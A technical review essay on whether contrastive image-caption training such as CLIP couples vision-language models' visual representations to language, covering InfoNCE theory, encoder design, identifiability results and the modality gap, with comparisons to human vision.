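# Whether training on captioned images ties a model's vision to language, and how human vision compares

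## How image-text models and human beings learn to see

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer program that takes in images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts, describe photographs and answer questions about what a camera shows. Most VLMs contain a vision encoder, which turns pixels into lists of numbers. Developers have usually trained this encoder on captioned images.

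Because of this training, some researchers suspect that vision in these models is coupled to language. Coupling is the degree to which words and sentences organise a system's visual representations, or to which one can read those representations as words and sentences. If the encoder learned from captions which differences between pictures matter, it should register what people tend to write down and neglect what they don't. Human beings seem to start with vision, before language. A baby looks, reaches and crawls for most of a year before saying a word, so captions aren't what organises its vision.

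Researchers dispute whether caption training ties a model's vision to language, and whether human vision is independent of language. The tie in models may come instead from the language model attached to the image encoder. In people, decades of using language could have changed how an adult sees.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a strong case in *VLMs Need Words* that the vision of vision-language models (VLMs) is tied to language. They showed VLMs two photographs of the same kind of object, marked a point on one and asked which of four points on the other corresponded to it. The models did better when the point lay on a part with a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, than on a part without one, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. Shahgir and colleagues think that VLMs turn what is in the image into words where they can and compare the words, and that they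 fall back on vague and often false descriptions where no word fits. They attribute this to the usual training pipeline, not the architecture, but language enters that pipeline at more than one stage.

### CLIP and its shared space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model whose approach many later vision encoders follow. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that input. A final matrix multiplication gives both lists the same length, so a photograph of a heron and the words "a heron standing in a pond" become two points in the same space.

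Closeness in this space means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The upper part multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The lower part divides by the lengths of the lists, so that only direction counts. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) changes neither result. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

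To train CLIP, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each training step they took 32,768 pairs and scored every image against every text, about a billion combinations in all. A loss function called InfoNCE compared each true partner with all the others in the batch, which raised the similarity of the real pairs and lowered that of the rest. Training of this kind is called contrastive image-text training. Both of CLIP's encoders started from random weights, so all of the image encoder's visual features came from the matching task.

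Before they tried matching, they trained a network to write out each caption word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. Replacing that prediction with matching made learning another four times more efficient, because the network only had to find the right text as a whole, without producing its wording.

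The shared space also lets CLIP classify images without further training. One embeds the category names with the text encoder and assigns each picture to the nearest name. With this method, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on. The output of the image encoder is therefore, in at least one sense, coupled to language by design. Experiments are needed to determine how far this coupling extends into the encoder's earlier layers and how much of it remains when developers use the encoder for another purpose.

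### How developers assemble a VLM

CLIP only produces embeddings to compare, so it cannot answer a question. To get text answers, developers join a vision encoder to a language model through a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for words.

The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) are a typical current example. Their encoder is SigLIP 2, a descendant of CLIP from Google. The software cuts a large picture into as many as twelve tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole. SigLIP 2 turns each tile into 729 vectors, one for each patch in a 27 by 27 grid. A reshaping step merges these in threes, leaving 243, and a two-layer connector passes them to Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba, where they join the words in the input sequence. A picture at full resolution can therefore take up about 3,200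 positions of that sequence.

Contrastive training scores a single vector per picture, while the language model in a VLM usually receives hundreds of vectors, each tied to a place in the image. Captions shape these patch vectors only indirectly, because the patch vectors feed into the single one. Evidence that CLIP's final embedding is language-like therefore does not necessarily apply to the patch vectors a VLM uses.

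The second stage of training teaches the assembled system to answer questions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, followed a common procedure of training the connector alone, then the connector and the language model together, with the encoder frozen throughout. Other developers also train the encoder, and Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, describe a general shift toward doing so.

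Language can therefore enter during the encoder's contrastive pretraining and during later joint training with a language model. The joint stage matters even when the encoder stays frozen, because everything after the encoder learns to turn visual vectors into words. When the encoder is free to change, errors in predicting words alter it too. Testing only the finished VLM cannot separate the effects of the two stages, so it is hard to infer the effects of contrastive training from a VLM's answers.

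### Which encoders the models of 2026 use

Most current VLMs still build on a pretrained vision encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) used SigLIP 2 as their example of one in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by their average score on eleven tests, and versions of SigLIP 2 hold the top nine places.

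Some developers have dropped the contrastive stage. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot started the vision encoder of Kimi-VL from SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2 (*Kimi-VL Technical Report*, 2025). For its later model Kimi K3, it trained the encoder from scratch on next-token prediction, the task of guessing the next piece of text, according to the Youtu Foundation Model Team's *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026). The Youtu team started with the encoder from another VLM, Qwen3-VL, and trained it further together with the language model.

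A few models have no vision encoder. In its 12-billion-parameter model, Google DeepMind's Gemma team replaced an encoder of 550 million parameters with a single matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters, applied to patches of raw pixels (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models without encoders to handle text, sound and images together.

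Vision training that is not contrastive can still depend on language. Chen and colleagues found that as an encoder-free model learned to use images, its error on multimodal data fell slowly for a long time and then dropped sharply. Over the same period, the share of attention that one of its middle layers gave to the image rose from 0.217 to 0.645. They attribute this pattern to the training, which scores only the text. On their account, image positions get a learning signal only when text positions use them, and text positions do not use them until they carry useful information. If that is right, every visual feature in such a model exists because it helped to predict words. The same holds for an encoder like Kimi K3's, which never went through a contrastive stage.

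Nobody can yet say whether contrastive pretraining will remain the norm. Brown and colleagues trained a set of models from scratch, on the same data and with the same total computation, and found that an encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one pretrained separately. Models without an encoder did worse at answering questions about images, at every size. Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model takes. Brown and colleagues' largest training runs exceeded that figure, and the gap remained. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because the groups count computation differently and Chen and colleagues measured prediction error rather than accuracy on questions. Still, the gap that Brown and colleagues measured deserves more weight than Chen and colleagues'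 extrapolation.

For some models, the question has no public answer. The other Gemma 4 models have frozen vision encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the encoders' size and layout but not their training objective. Developers of closed commercial models generally publish even less, and most of the evidence about coupling between vision and language comes from models whose internals outsiders can examine.

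### Models that learn from images alone

To find out what captions contribute, researchers need models that learned to see without them. They can use self-supervised vision models, which are encoders trained on images without captions or labels. DINO, the best-known family, learns to give matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. Another method, the masked autoencoder, hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.

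The obvious comparison, between the published CLIP and the published DINO, cannot isolate the effect of captions because CLIP also trained on about thirty times as many images. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the totals, counting repeats, at 12.8 billion for CLIP and 384 million for DINO. Language may also have influenced which images both models saw. Radford and colleagues gathered CLIP's data by searching for half a million words and phrases, and the original DINO learned from ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted under 1,000 named categories. An encoder trained without captions can therefore still learn mostly from images of things that have names.

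Researchers compare such encoders with two simple tools. One is the linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers for each category and picks the category with the highest total. Researchers train only these weights, not the encoder, so a good score means that the information was already in the embedding in a form that is easy to extract. With linear probes, Liu and colleagues got 79.5% on ImageNet from the published CLIP and 76.1% from the published DINO. On telling car models apart, CLIP scored 80.8% and DINO 61.2%. A good score doesn't show that the system uses the information, and a low score may only mean that the information is harder to extract.

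Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without a classifier. Researchers show both systems the same items, say a hundred pictures, and calculate how similar each system's responses are to the two items in every possible pair. A hundred pictures give 4,950 pairs, so each system has a list of 4,950 similarities, and the correlation between the two lists measures the agreement. The systems need nothing else in common, so the method can compare a network with a brain, or an image encoder with a text encoder. Its weakness is that agreement has many possible causes. Dogs resemble wolves in photographs, and the words "dog" and "wolf" appear in similar sentences, so a vision model and a language model may both represent them as similar because both reflect the same animals.

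### Three meanings of "language-like"

People who call a model's vision language-like may be making quite different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

They may mean that images and texts share a similarity structure, so pictures the system treats as close also have close descriptions. Representational similarity analysis tests this directly.

They may mean a naming advantage, in which the system represents or uses things that have a common name better than things that don't. Shahgir and colleagues found such an advantage. Words are discrete, but visual concepts are often hard to divide into discrete units, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) points out, so we would expect a system that relied on words to lose visual distinctions that words don't capture. A naming advantage could arise in the encoder. It could equally arise in the language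 model, even if the encoder was never trained on captions.

Or they may mean that the visual representation combines parts the way a sentence does, so that a red cube on a blue sphere and a blue cube on a red sphere are represented as different arrangements of the same parts. This is by far the strongest of the claims, and a shared similarity structure does not imply it. In their early experiments, Radford and colleagues paired contrastive training with a text encoder that discarded word order. Such an encoder treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same text, yet it could still bring pictures of dogs close to sentences about dogs.

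In the human brain, the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes, recognises objects, faces and scenes. The language network, a set of areas mostly on the left side, responds to sentences in speech, writing and sign. Their separation is only weak evidence about whether vision and language are coupled, because two separate areas can still represent the same pairs of things as similar. Language may also help visual memory, since a person may remember a nameable shape better than a nameless one by silently saying its name.

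## What the contrastive objective rewards, and what it ignores

The case for coupling begins with the loss function. Working out which encoder would reach the lowest possible loss shows which properties of a picture that encoder must represent and which it can leave out. Theorists have done this for several idealised versions of CLIP's training and found much the same encoder each time, one that keeps what pictures and captions reveal about each other. Real encoders only partly match it.

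### InfoNCE on a batch of three

Take a batch of N image-caption pairs and let s(i, k) be the cosine similarity of image i and caption k, so that s(i, i) belongs to a true pair. InfoNCE divides every similarity by the temperature τ, a positive number that CLIP learns along with its encoders. It then converts the results into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. One half of the loss concerns the choice of a caption for each image:

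L(image → text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

The other half concerns the choice of an image for each caption, so the lower sum runs over images:

L(text → image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(k, i)/τ) ]

CLIP's loss is the average of the two.

Suppose there are three pairs, and every true pair has a cosine of 0.30 and every mismatched pair 0.20. Dividing by a temperature of 0.05 turns these into 6 and 4. The true caption then gets a probability of exp(6) / (exp(6) + 2 exp(4)), or about 0.79, and the loss is −log 0.79, about 0.24. At a temperature of 0.01 the same cosines become 30 and 20, the true caption's probability is about 0.9999 and the loss is about 0.00009. At a temperature of 1 the probability is only 0.36, close to the 0.33 of a random guess.

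A low temperature also concentrates the training on the wrong captions most similar to the image. Suppose an image is compared with two wrong captions, with cosine similarities of 0.29 and 0.20. At a temperature of 1, the two get almost equal probabilities. At 0.01, the caption at 0.29 gets more than 99.9% of the probability assigned to wrong captions, so nearly all the pressure to separate the image from wrong captions comes from that one.

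Batch size matters too. With CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs and a temperature of 0.01, a cosine of 0.30 for the true caption and 0.20 for each wrong one gives the true caption a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.91. Picking the right caption out of thousands takes a much more detailed description of the picture than picking it out of three. But at any batch size, encoding a difference between two pictures lowers the loss only if it helps match pictures with captions.

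### The best possible score

InfoNCE comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who also derived the score that minimises it. Take an image x and N captions. One caption comes from p(y|x), the distribution of captions that go with this image, and the others come from p(y), the distribution of captions in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption yᵢ is the true partner is

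[ p(yᵢ|x) / p(yᵢ) ] / Σₖ [ p(yₖ|x) / p(yₖ) ]

The probabilities inside InfoNCE have the same form, with exp(s/τ) in place of the ratio p(y|x)/p(y). The loss is therefore lowest when exp(s/τ) is proportional to that ratio. The ratio equals p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)), which measures how much more often the image and the caption occur together than they would by chance. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information.

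"Proportional" leaves some freedom. A factor that depends only on the image cancels when one chooses among captions, and a factor that depends only on the caption cancels when one chooses among images. Because CLIP's loss contains both choices, only a factor that is the same for every image and every caption can remain:

s(x, y)/τ = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)) ] + constant

Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) give the result in this two-way form in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

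A hypothetical collection of captioned images illustrates what the formula requires of an encoder. Dogs appear in 10% of the images, the word "dog" appears in 10% of the captions, and 8% of the image-caption pairs have both.

| | Share of pairs | Share expected by chance | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in image, "dog" in caption | 8% | 1% | 8 | 2.08 |
| Dog in image, no "dog" in caption | 2% | 9% | 0.22 | −1.50 |
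| No dog in image, "dog" in caption | 2% | 9% | 0.22 | −1.50 |
| Neither | 88% | 81% | 1.09 | 0.08 |

For a caption containing "dog", the ideal score is 3.58 higher for a picture with a dog than for one without. At a temperature of 0.05, that is a difference of 0.18 in cosine similarity. An encoder can't produce this difference if it can't tell whether a picture contains a dog.

Now suppose that light falls from the left in half the images, regardless of the caption. Left-lit pictures with "dog" in the caption make up 5% of all pairs, exactly the share expected by chance. The ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0, and the same is true for every other combination of lighting and caption. The ideal score doesn't depend on the light's direction, so encoding that direction can't lower the loss.

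Most visual properties lie somewhere between the dog and the light. Uesaka and colleagues show that at the optimum the loss, apart from a term for the number of candidates, equals the negative of the average log ratio over all true pairs, which is the mutual information between images and captions. If one caption in 200 mentions light from the left, and only when it is true, the light contributes about 0.0035 to that average, a fiftieth of the dog's contribution of about 0.18. A network with limited capacity and training time can therefore reduce its loss much more by learning to represent the dog.

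Mutual information, an average over log ratios, explains too little about CLIP, though many accounts describe CLIP as maximising it. The description rests on the inequality I ≥ log N − L from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still uses it. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025) argue that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. When they changed the loss to estimate it accurately, the features did no better at later tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from learning the ratios themselves. The individual ratios, rather than their average, also bear on coupling.

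### Which features win when space is short

An embedding has a fixed length, which may be too short to capture the ideal scores. Uesaka and colleagues point out that if embeddings have d numbers, the table of scores between images and captions has a rank of at most d + 1, counting the constant, which means roughly that it can contain only that many independent patterns. The true table of log ratios for the world's pictures and captions presumably contains many more, so embeddings of any fixed length would lose some of them. In *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Stuart and Wolf (2026) prove that a pair of separate encoders like CLIP's can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts as closely as one likes. The two results are compatible because closer approximations may need longer embeddings.

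*Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) shows what information is lost when the encoders are linear, meaning that each is a single matrix multiplication. The analysis uses the cross-covariance, a table with a row for every image feature and a column for every text feature, in which each entry measures how much the two vary together. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into pairs of directions, one in image space and one in text space, and ranks the pairs by strength. Nakada and colleagues proved that each step of gradient descent on the contrastive loss moves the encoders towards the strongest pairs. With embeddings of length r, the encoders keep the top r pairs and drop the rest.

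In the same invented collection, grass appears in 30% of images and 5% of captions, and 4% of pairs have it in both. It occurs independently of dogs. The covariance of two yes-or-no features is the share of pairs with both minus the share expected by chance. That is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07 for dogs, 0.04 − 0.015 = 0.025 for grass, and 0 for light from the left. An embedding with one dimension encodes dogs, and one with two dimensions encodes dogs and grass. Adding more dimensions does not make it encode light from the left.

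Principal component analysis, a standard method that uses the images alone, keeps the directions in which the images vary most. A feature present in a share p of images has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the light, 0.21 for the grass and 0.09 for the dog. The method therefore ranks the light first and the dog last, and the captions reverse that order. The simplest argument for coupling is that captions change which differences between the same images count.

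The result for the plain cross-covariance holds only for a simplified, linear loss. InfoNCE weights the entries according to the current state of the encoders, so the table changes at every step. Nakada and colleagues also showed that, with the linear loss, the encoders still recover the shared features when some training pairs are mismatched, so long as a fixed share of the pairs is correct. This matters for captions that come from the web.

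### Recovering what pictures and captions share

Real encoders are far from linear, but Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for flexible encoders in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They assume that hidden factors generate each image-text pair. Content factors are the same in the image and the text, style factors may differ between the two, and some factors belong to only one, such as the background noise in a photograph or the phrasing of a sentence. Under these assumptions, encoders that minimise the loss recover only the content factors, and they recover them as a block. This means that the content factors can be computed from the embedding and vice versa, though no single number in the embedding need correspond to a single factor.

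The proof needs strong assumptions. The number of mismatched pairs must tend to infinity, the embedding must have exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors, and all factors must vary continuously, which words do not. The functions that turn factors into images and texts must also be invertible, so that no information about the factors is lost.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested the result on computer-rendered scenes in which a spotlight shone on a coloured object. The captions gave the object's shape and position, and named its colour in a way that only loosely matched the image. After training, the image encoder's output contained shape and position whenever it had more than three or four dimensions. It also contained the object's colour when it had enough dimensions. It mostly lost rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, whatever its size. The text encoder's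 output partly preserved phrasing, which the researchers attributed to phrasing being a discrete factor.

Later work has removed some of the assumptions. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, dropped the requirement that the size of the embedding match the number of shared factors. In their demonstration, two datasets of twenty variables each had two variables in common. The embeddings had three dimensions, but after training they used only two, and the temperature fell towards zero. They prove that this happens generally when the temperature is learned, provided that some pair of encoders could make the embeddings of true pairs coincide while keeping all the shared information. Photographs and captions don't satisfy that condition well. As Uesaka and colleagues observe, "a photo of dogs" fits many pictures,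 and a photo of poodles fits several captions. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) extends the recovery of shared factors to any number of modalities and learns the private factors separately, but its guarantee still requires infinitely many mismatched pairs.

### Captions as a filter

Captions leave out most of what people see and sometimes get it wrong. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) model both faults in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. They assume that an image contains all the meaningful factors of a scene, while its caption omits some and randomly alters others, so a large black cat might become "a cat that is red color". They prove that the ideal image encoder depends only on the factors that captions both mention and report faithfully. If captions omit the cat's size and randomly alter its color, the encoder keeps only its shape. More data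 of the same kind doesn't help, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

In their simulation, scenes had ten meaningful factors, and the captions included between one and ten of them. When the factors were independent, a small network could predict the included ones from the embeddings almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the factors were correlated, some omitted ones became partly predictable. Photographs of objects with known colour, shape, size, camera height and background gave a similar pattern. An encoder can therefore learn about things the captions omit when they correlate with things the captions mention. If captions never mention snow but often mention skis, an encoder may pick up a good deal about snow.

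Cai and colleagues then searched the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for 146 visual concepts in fifteen groups. On average, each colour appeared in 2.16% of captions, each object in 1.63%, each kind of photographic post-processing in 0.0118%, and each stereotype in 0.0003%. Two models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, classified animals and objects better than emotions or the traits people read into a face. This agrees with the theory but supports it only weakly, because emotions may be harder to see and the counts don't show how often each concept was present in the pictures.

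The proof uses a substitute for InfoNCE that is easier to analyse, and the two may have different optima. Daunhawer and colleagues use the same substitute. It rewards placing the embeddings of a true pair at the same point and spreading embeddings out in general. The proof depends heavily on the requirement that true pairs coincide.

### Where the argument weakens

Training doesn't necessarily remove a feature that doesn't help lower the loss. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the captions use only the first, so that every caption is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The images (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) then get identical scores, 0.8 with one kind of caption and −0.8 with the other. An encoder could use the sign of the second number to record the direction of the light without raising the loss. The recovery theorems exclude this because they require paired embeddings to coincide. But the true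 pairs in the batch of three had a cosine of only 0.30, which puts 91% of the image embedding's squared length at right angles to its caption.

Encoders retain things that captions hardly ever mention. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on 47 frozen encoders to detect how a photograph had been processed. The contrastive image-text models did best, and some identified the level of JPEG compression, the sharpening and the resizing more than 80% of the time. Self-supervised models generally did worst. In a separate test, Ramos and colleagues checked whether each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. For a version of CLIP, 70% did, compared with 54% for DINOv2, a later member of the DINO family.

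A simple reading of the filter argument predicts the opposite of these results. Ramos and colleagues trace the results to augmentation, the deliberate distortion of training images. Self-supervised training crops and recolours images heavily, which teaches a network to disregard such changes, while contrastive image-text training distorts them much less. Another possibility is that image processing does correlate with captions, since product photographs and phone snapshots differ in both processing and captions. The ratio would then not be 1, and the theory would predict the traces. Either way, one can't infer what an encoder has lost just from what captions leave out.

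Earlier layers may hold even more information, because the loss applies only to the final embedding and a network can carry information through many layers and discard it at the end. Uesaka and colleagues trained an ordinary CLIP model on about 12 million captioned images and ran linear probes on thirteen classification tests. The average accuracy was 77.89% on the final embeddings and 81.03% on the vectors just before the last matrix multiplication. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which describes a family of contrastively trained encoders from Meta, reports that the most generally useful features are in the middle of the network, not at its output. Both findings give another reason not to judge a VLM's visual vectors by CLIP's final embedding. They don't show that the earlier layers are free of language, especially since most of Uesaka and colleagues' tests asked for named categories.

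The image encoder also shares no weights with the text encoder. The loss doesn't compare their intermediate states, so the two could produce matching outputs through unrelated computations. Image and text embeddings don't even have to occupy the same region of the shared space, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. In practice they tend to occupy separate regions, as *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes.

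Influence also runs from images to language. The ratio of 8 for dogs exists because people write "dog" when they see one. Pointwise mutual information is symmetrical between image and caption, and the loss trains both encoders, so one could as well say that CLIP's training makes its text encoder visual. When captions follow distinctions that are already plain in the pictures, an encoder trained without captions might learn them too. Vision models and language models trained without image-caption pairs represent some of the same things as similar. The light and grass example shows that captions can reorder visual differences, but how much they do so in real collections has to be measured.

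### Is it the contrast or the captions?

The derivation of the best score doesn't depend on language and holds for any two things that occur together. When Van den Oord and colleagues first used InfoNCE, they used no captions. In one experiment, they trained a network to pick out the true continuation of a speech recording, up to a fraction of a second ahead, from other snippets of audio. A linear probe on the resulting features identified the speaker, out of 251 people, with 97.4% accuracy. What the features retained depended on what one moment of speech has in common with the next, which includes the speaker's voice.

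Stuart and Wolf note that many self-supervised vision methods fit the same scheme. These methods pair each picture with an altered copy of itself instead of a caption, and the model keeps the features that the alterations leave intact. Developers therefore also filter what the model learns when they choose the alterations. If they randomise the colours of every copy, for example, colour no longer helps the model match pictures.

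Captions can also be used without the contrastive loss. A network that writes captions has to estimate p(y|x), the probability of caption y given image x, which equals p(y) multiplied by the exponential of the pointwise mutual information between x and y. Only the second factor involves the image, so the ideal captioner and the ideal CLIP need exactly the same information about a picture. The losses may still differ in how fast a network learns and in what it learns first, but the theory gives no reason to think that an encoder trained to predict text, like Kimi K3's, would be less tied to language than one trained by matching. If training does tie vision to language, this suggests the cause is the captions rather than the choice of loss.

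### What follows for each kind of coupling

The theory best supports a shared similarity structure. If two images have the same ideal score with every caption, the difference between their embeddings is at right angles to all the caption embeddings. If the caption embeddings span the space, that difference must be zero, so images that match the same captions equally well get the same embedding, even if they look quite different. Uesaka and colleagues also show that when an encoder reaches the ideal score, a linear classifier on its embeddings comes close to the best possible classifier, provided that each category has a set of captions that reliably distinguishes it. Both results apply to the final embeddings at the optimum, which real encoders don't reach because of rank limits and finite training.

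The support for the naming advantage is more indirect. The loss depends on what captions reveal, and having a name is only one thing that makes a property likely to appear in them. Few captions mention anger, which has a name, while a bicycle shop's captions might describe the junction between handlebars and stem, which has no common name. The theory therefore predicts an advantage for what people caption, which will overlap with what they can name but isn't the same. Separating the two would require testing things that have names but that captions seldom mention. The prediction also concerns whole pictures, whereas Shahgir and colleagues asked about single points on an object, which a VLM has to judge from its patch vectors.

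The contrastive objective doesn't require sentence-like composition. The ideal score does distinguish a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere, since the two pictures go with different captions, and Stuart and Wolf's theorem means that separate encoders can represent the difference. But the loss on a given batch depends only on the captions in that batch. Unless the caption with the colours swapped is among them, an encoder that registers "red, blue, cube, sphere" but not which colour goes with which shape can do just as well. Even an encoder that did tell the two scenes apart would only have to give them different scores, which it could do with one unanalysed pattern for each scene, without representing the cube, the sphere or their colours as separate parts.

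## Why image and text embeddings stay apart after training

After training, CLIP still places pictures and captions in different parts of their shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022), and also found it in models that match text with videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. In CLIP's space, two photographs of unrelated things are usually closer to each other than either is to its own caption. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that caption training makes a model represent a picture much as it represents a sentence. Whether the gap is evidence against a tie between vision and language depends on what causes it.

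### Measuring the gap

CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere. Liang and colleagues averaged the image embeddings x, averaged the caption embeddings y, and took the distance between the two averages, or centroids:

gap = ‖ (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ ‖

The gap between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding can be at most 2. For CLIP, it was 0.82 on 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The squared gap equals the average similarity of two images, plus the average similarity of two captions, minus twice the average similarity of an image and a caption. Since 0.82² is 0.67, two items of the same kind are on average 0.34 more similar than an image and a caption. That is a large difference for CLIP. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues,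 2026) reports that images in a CLIP-style model had an average similarity of only about 0.33 with their own captions.

Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, measured the gap in several models, also on COCO:

| Model | Training | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, two sizes | Matching images with captions | 0.82, 0.82 |
| OpenCLIP, two sizes | The same, on other data | 0.82, 0.80 |
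| SigLIP | Judging each image-caption pair separately | 1.05 |
| SLIP, two sizes | CLIP's loss plus an image-only loss | 0.57, 0.49 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Temperature 0.01 | 0.88 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Temperature 1 | 0.007 |

SLIP's image-only loss rewards similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same picture. The two fine-tuned models started from the same CLIP and differ only in temperature. Mistretta and colleagues removed the gap by retraining only the final layers, which map each encoder's output into the shared space. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the earlier layers, which supply the patch vectors that a VLM uses.

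The gap can be zero even when true pairs don't coincide, because two clouds of points can have the same centre but different arrangements. A large gap may involve only a small part of the embedding. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that most of the numbers in CLIP's embeddings have similar averages for images and captions, and that two of the numbers are enough to tell images and captions apart perfectly.

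### Why the loss tolerates a gap

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that if the encoders can place embeddings anywhere on the sphere, the contrastive loss is lowest when the image and text embeddings in every true pair coincide, leaving no gap, and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere.

But embeddings with a gap can do just as well if the temperature can change. Suppose one adds an extra number to every embedding, a for images and −a for captions, and shrinks the other numbers so that the length stays 1. An image and a caption that had similarity s now have similarity

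(1 − a²)s − a²

The same a² is subtracted from every pair's score, so it cancels in the loss. The factor 1 − a² shrinks the differences between scores, but lowering the temperature by the same factor compensates exactly. When a is 0.41, which by itself produces a gap of 0.82, the temperature has to fall by 17%.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, using a two-dimensional example. Once every image is closer to its own caption than to any other, the loss is nearly zero, and so is the gradient that would pull the image and caption embeddings together. This explains why a gap adds so little to the loss, but not why training ends with one.

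### Narrow cones before training

Liang and colleagues trace part of the gap to the encoders' state before training. A network with random weights produces embeddings that all point in nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two inputs was 0.99. The nonlinear functions between the layers cause most of this similarity, and each set of random weights produces its own direction. CLIP's two encoders start from different random weights, so their embeddings start in two separate narrow cones.

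Liang and colleagues tested how much the starting gap between image and text embeddings matters by training two CLIP models from scratch on COCO. One started with the usual gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the starting gap to 0.04. After training, the gap was 0.75. The starting gap affects the final one, but training can open a large gap even when there is almost none at the start.

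Chowers and colleagues describe how training could preserve an existing gap between image and text embeddings. They prove that when the two groups are tight and far apart, gradient descent first evens out the differences along the line between them. After that, under some further conditions, the embeddings stop moving along that line, and images and captions line up only in the other directions. The proof requires two separate groups at the start, so it doesn't apply to a gap that grows from 0.04 to 0.75.

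Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which the embeddings of each kind occupy only some of the available directions. They reject the cones as the cause because, in their analysis, the loss closes a gap between cones too. But if images and captions collapse into different planes, the gap can't shrink below the smallest angle between the planes. Other researchers had already attributed the gap to dimension collapse, and Chowers and colleagues responded with simulations in which the embeddings started equally spread in every direction and still ended with a gap. Yi and colleagues analysed the lowest point of the loss, while Chowers and colleagues analysed the path that training takes. Because real training may never reach the lowest point, the path seems a better guide to why trained models have a gap.

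### Captions that leave things out

Schrodi and colleagues think the main cause is that captions contain less information than pictures. An image encoder can't predict which of the many things in a picture the caption will mention, so it can't put the picture exactly where the caption is. It can still lower the loss by moving images away from the wrong captions. Since the loss compares images only with captions, this drives images and captions apart.

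They tested the idea on handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit, and they changed how many of the other properties the captions named while keeping the images the same. The gap shrank as the captions named more properties. With complete captions, training closed even a gap that was large at the start. They then trained CLIP on about 12 million captioned web images, using either full captions or captions cut to a half or a quarter of their length. Shorter captions produced larger gaps.

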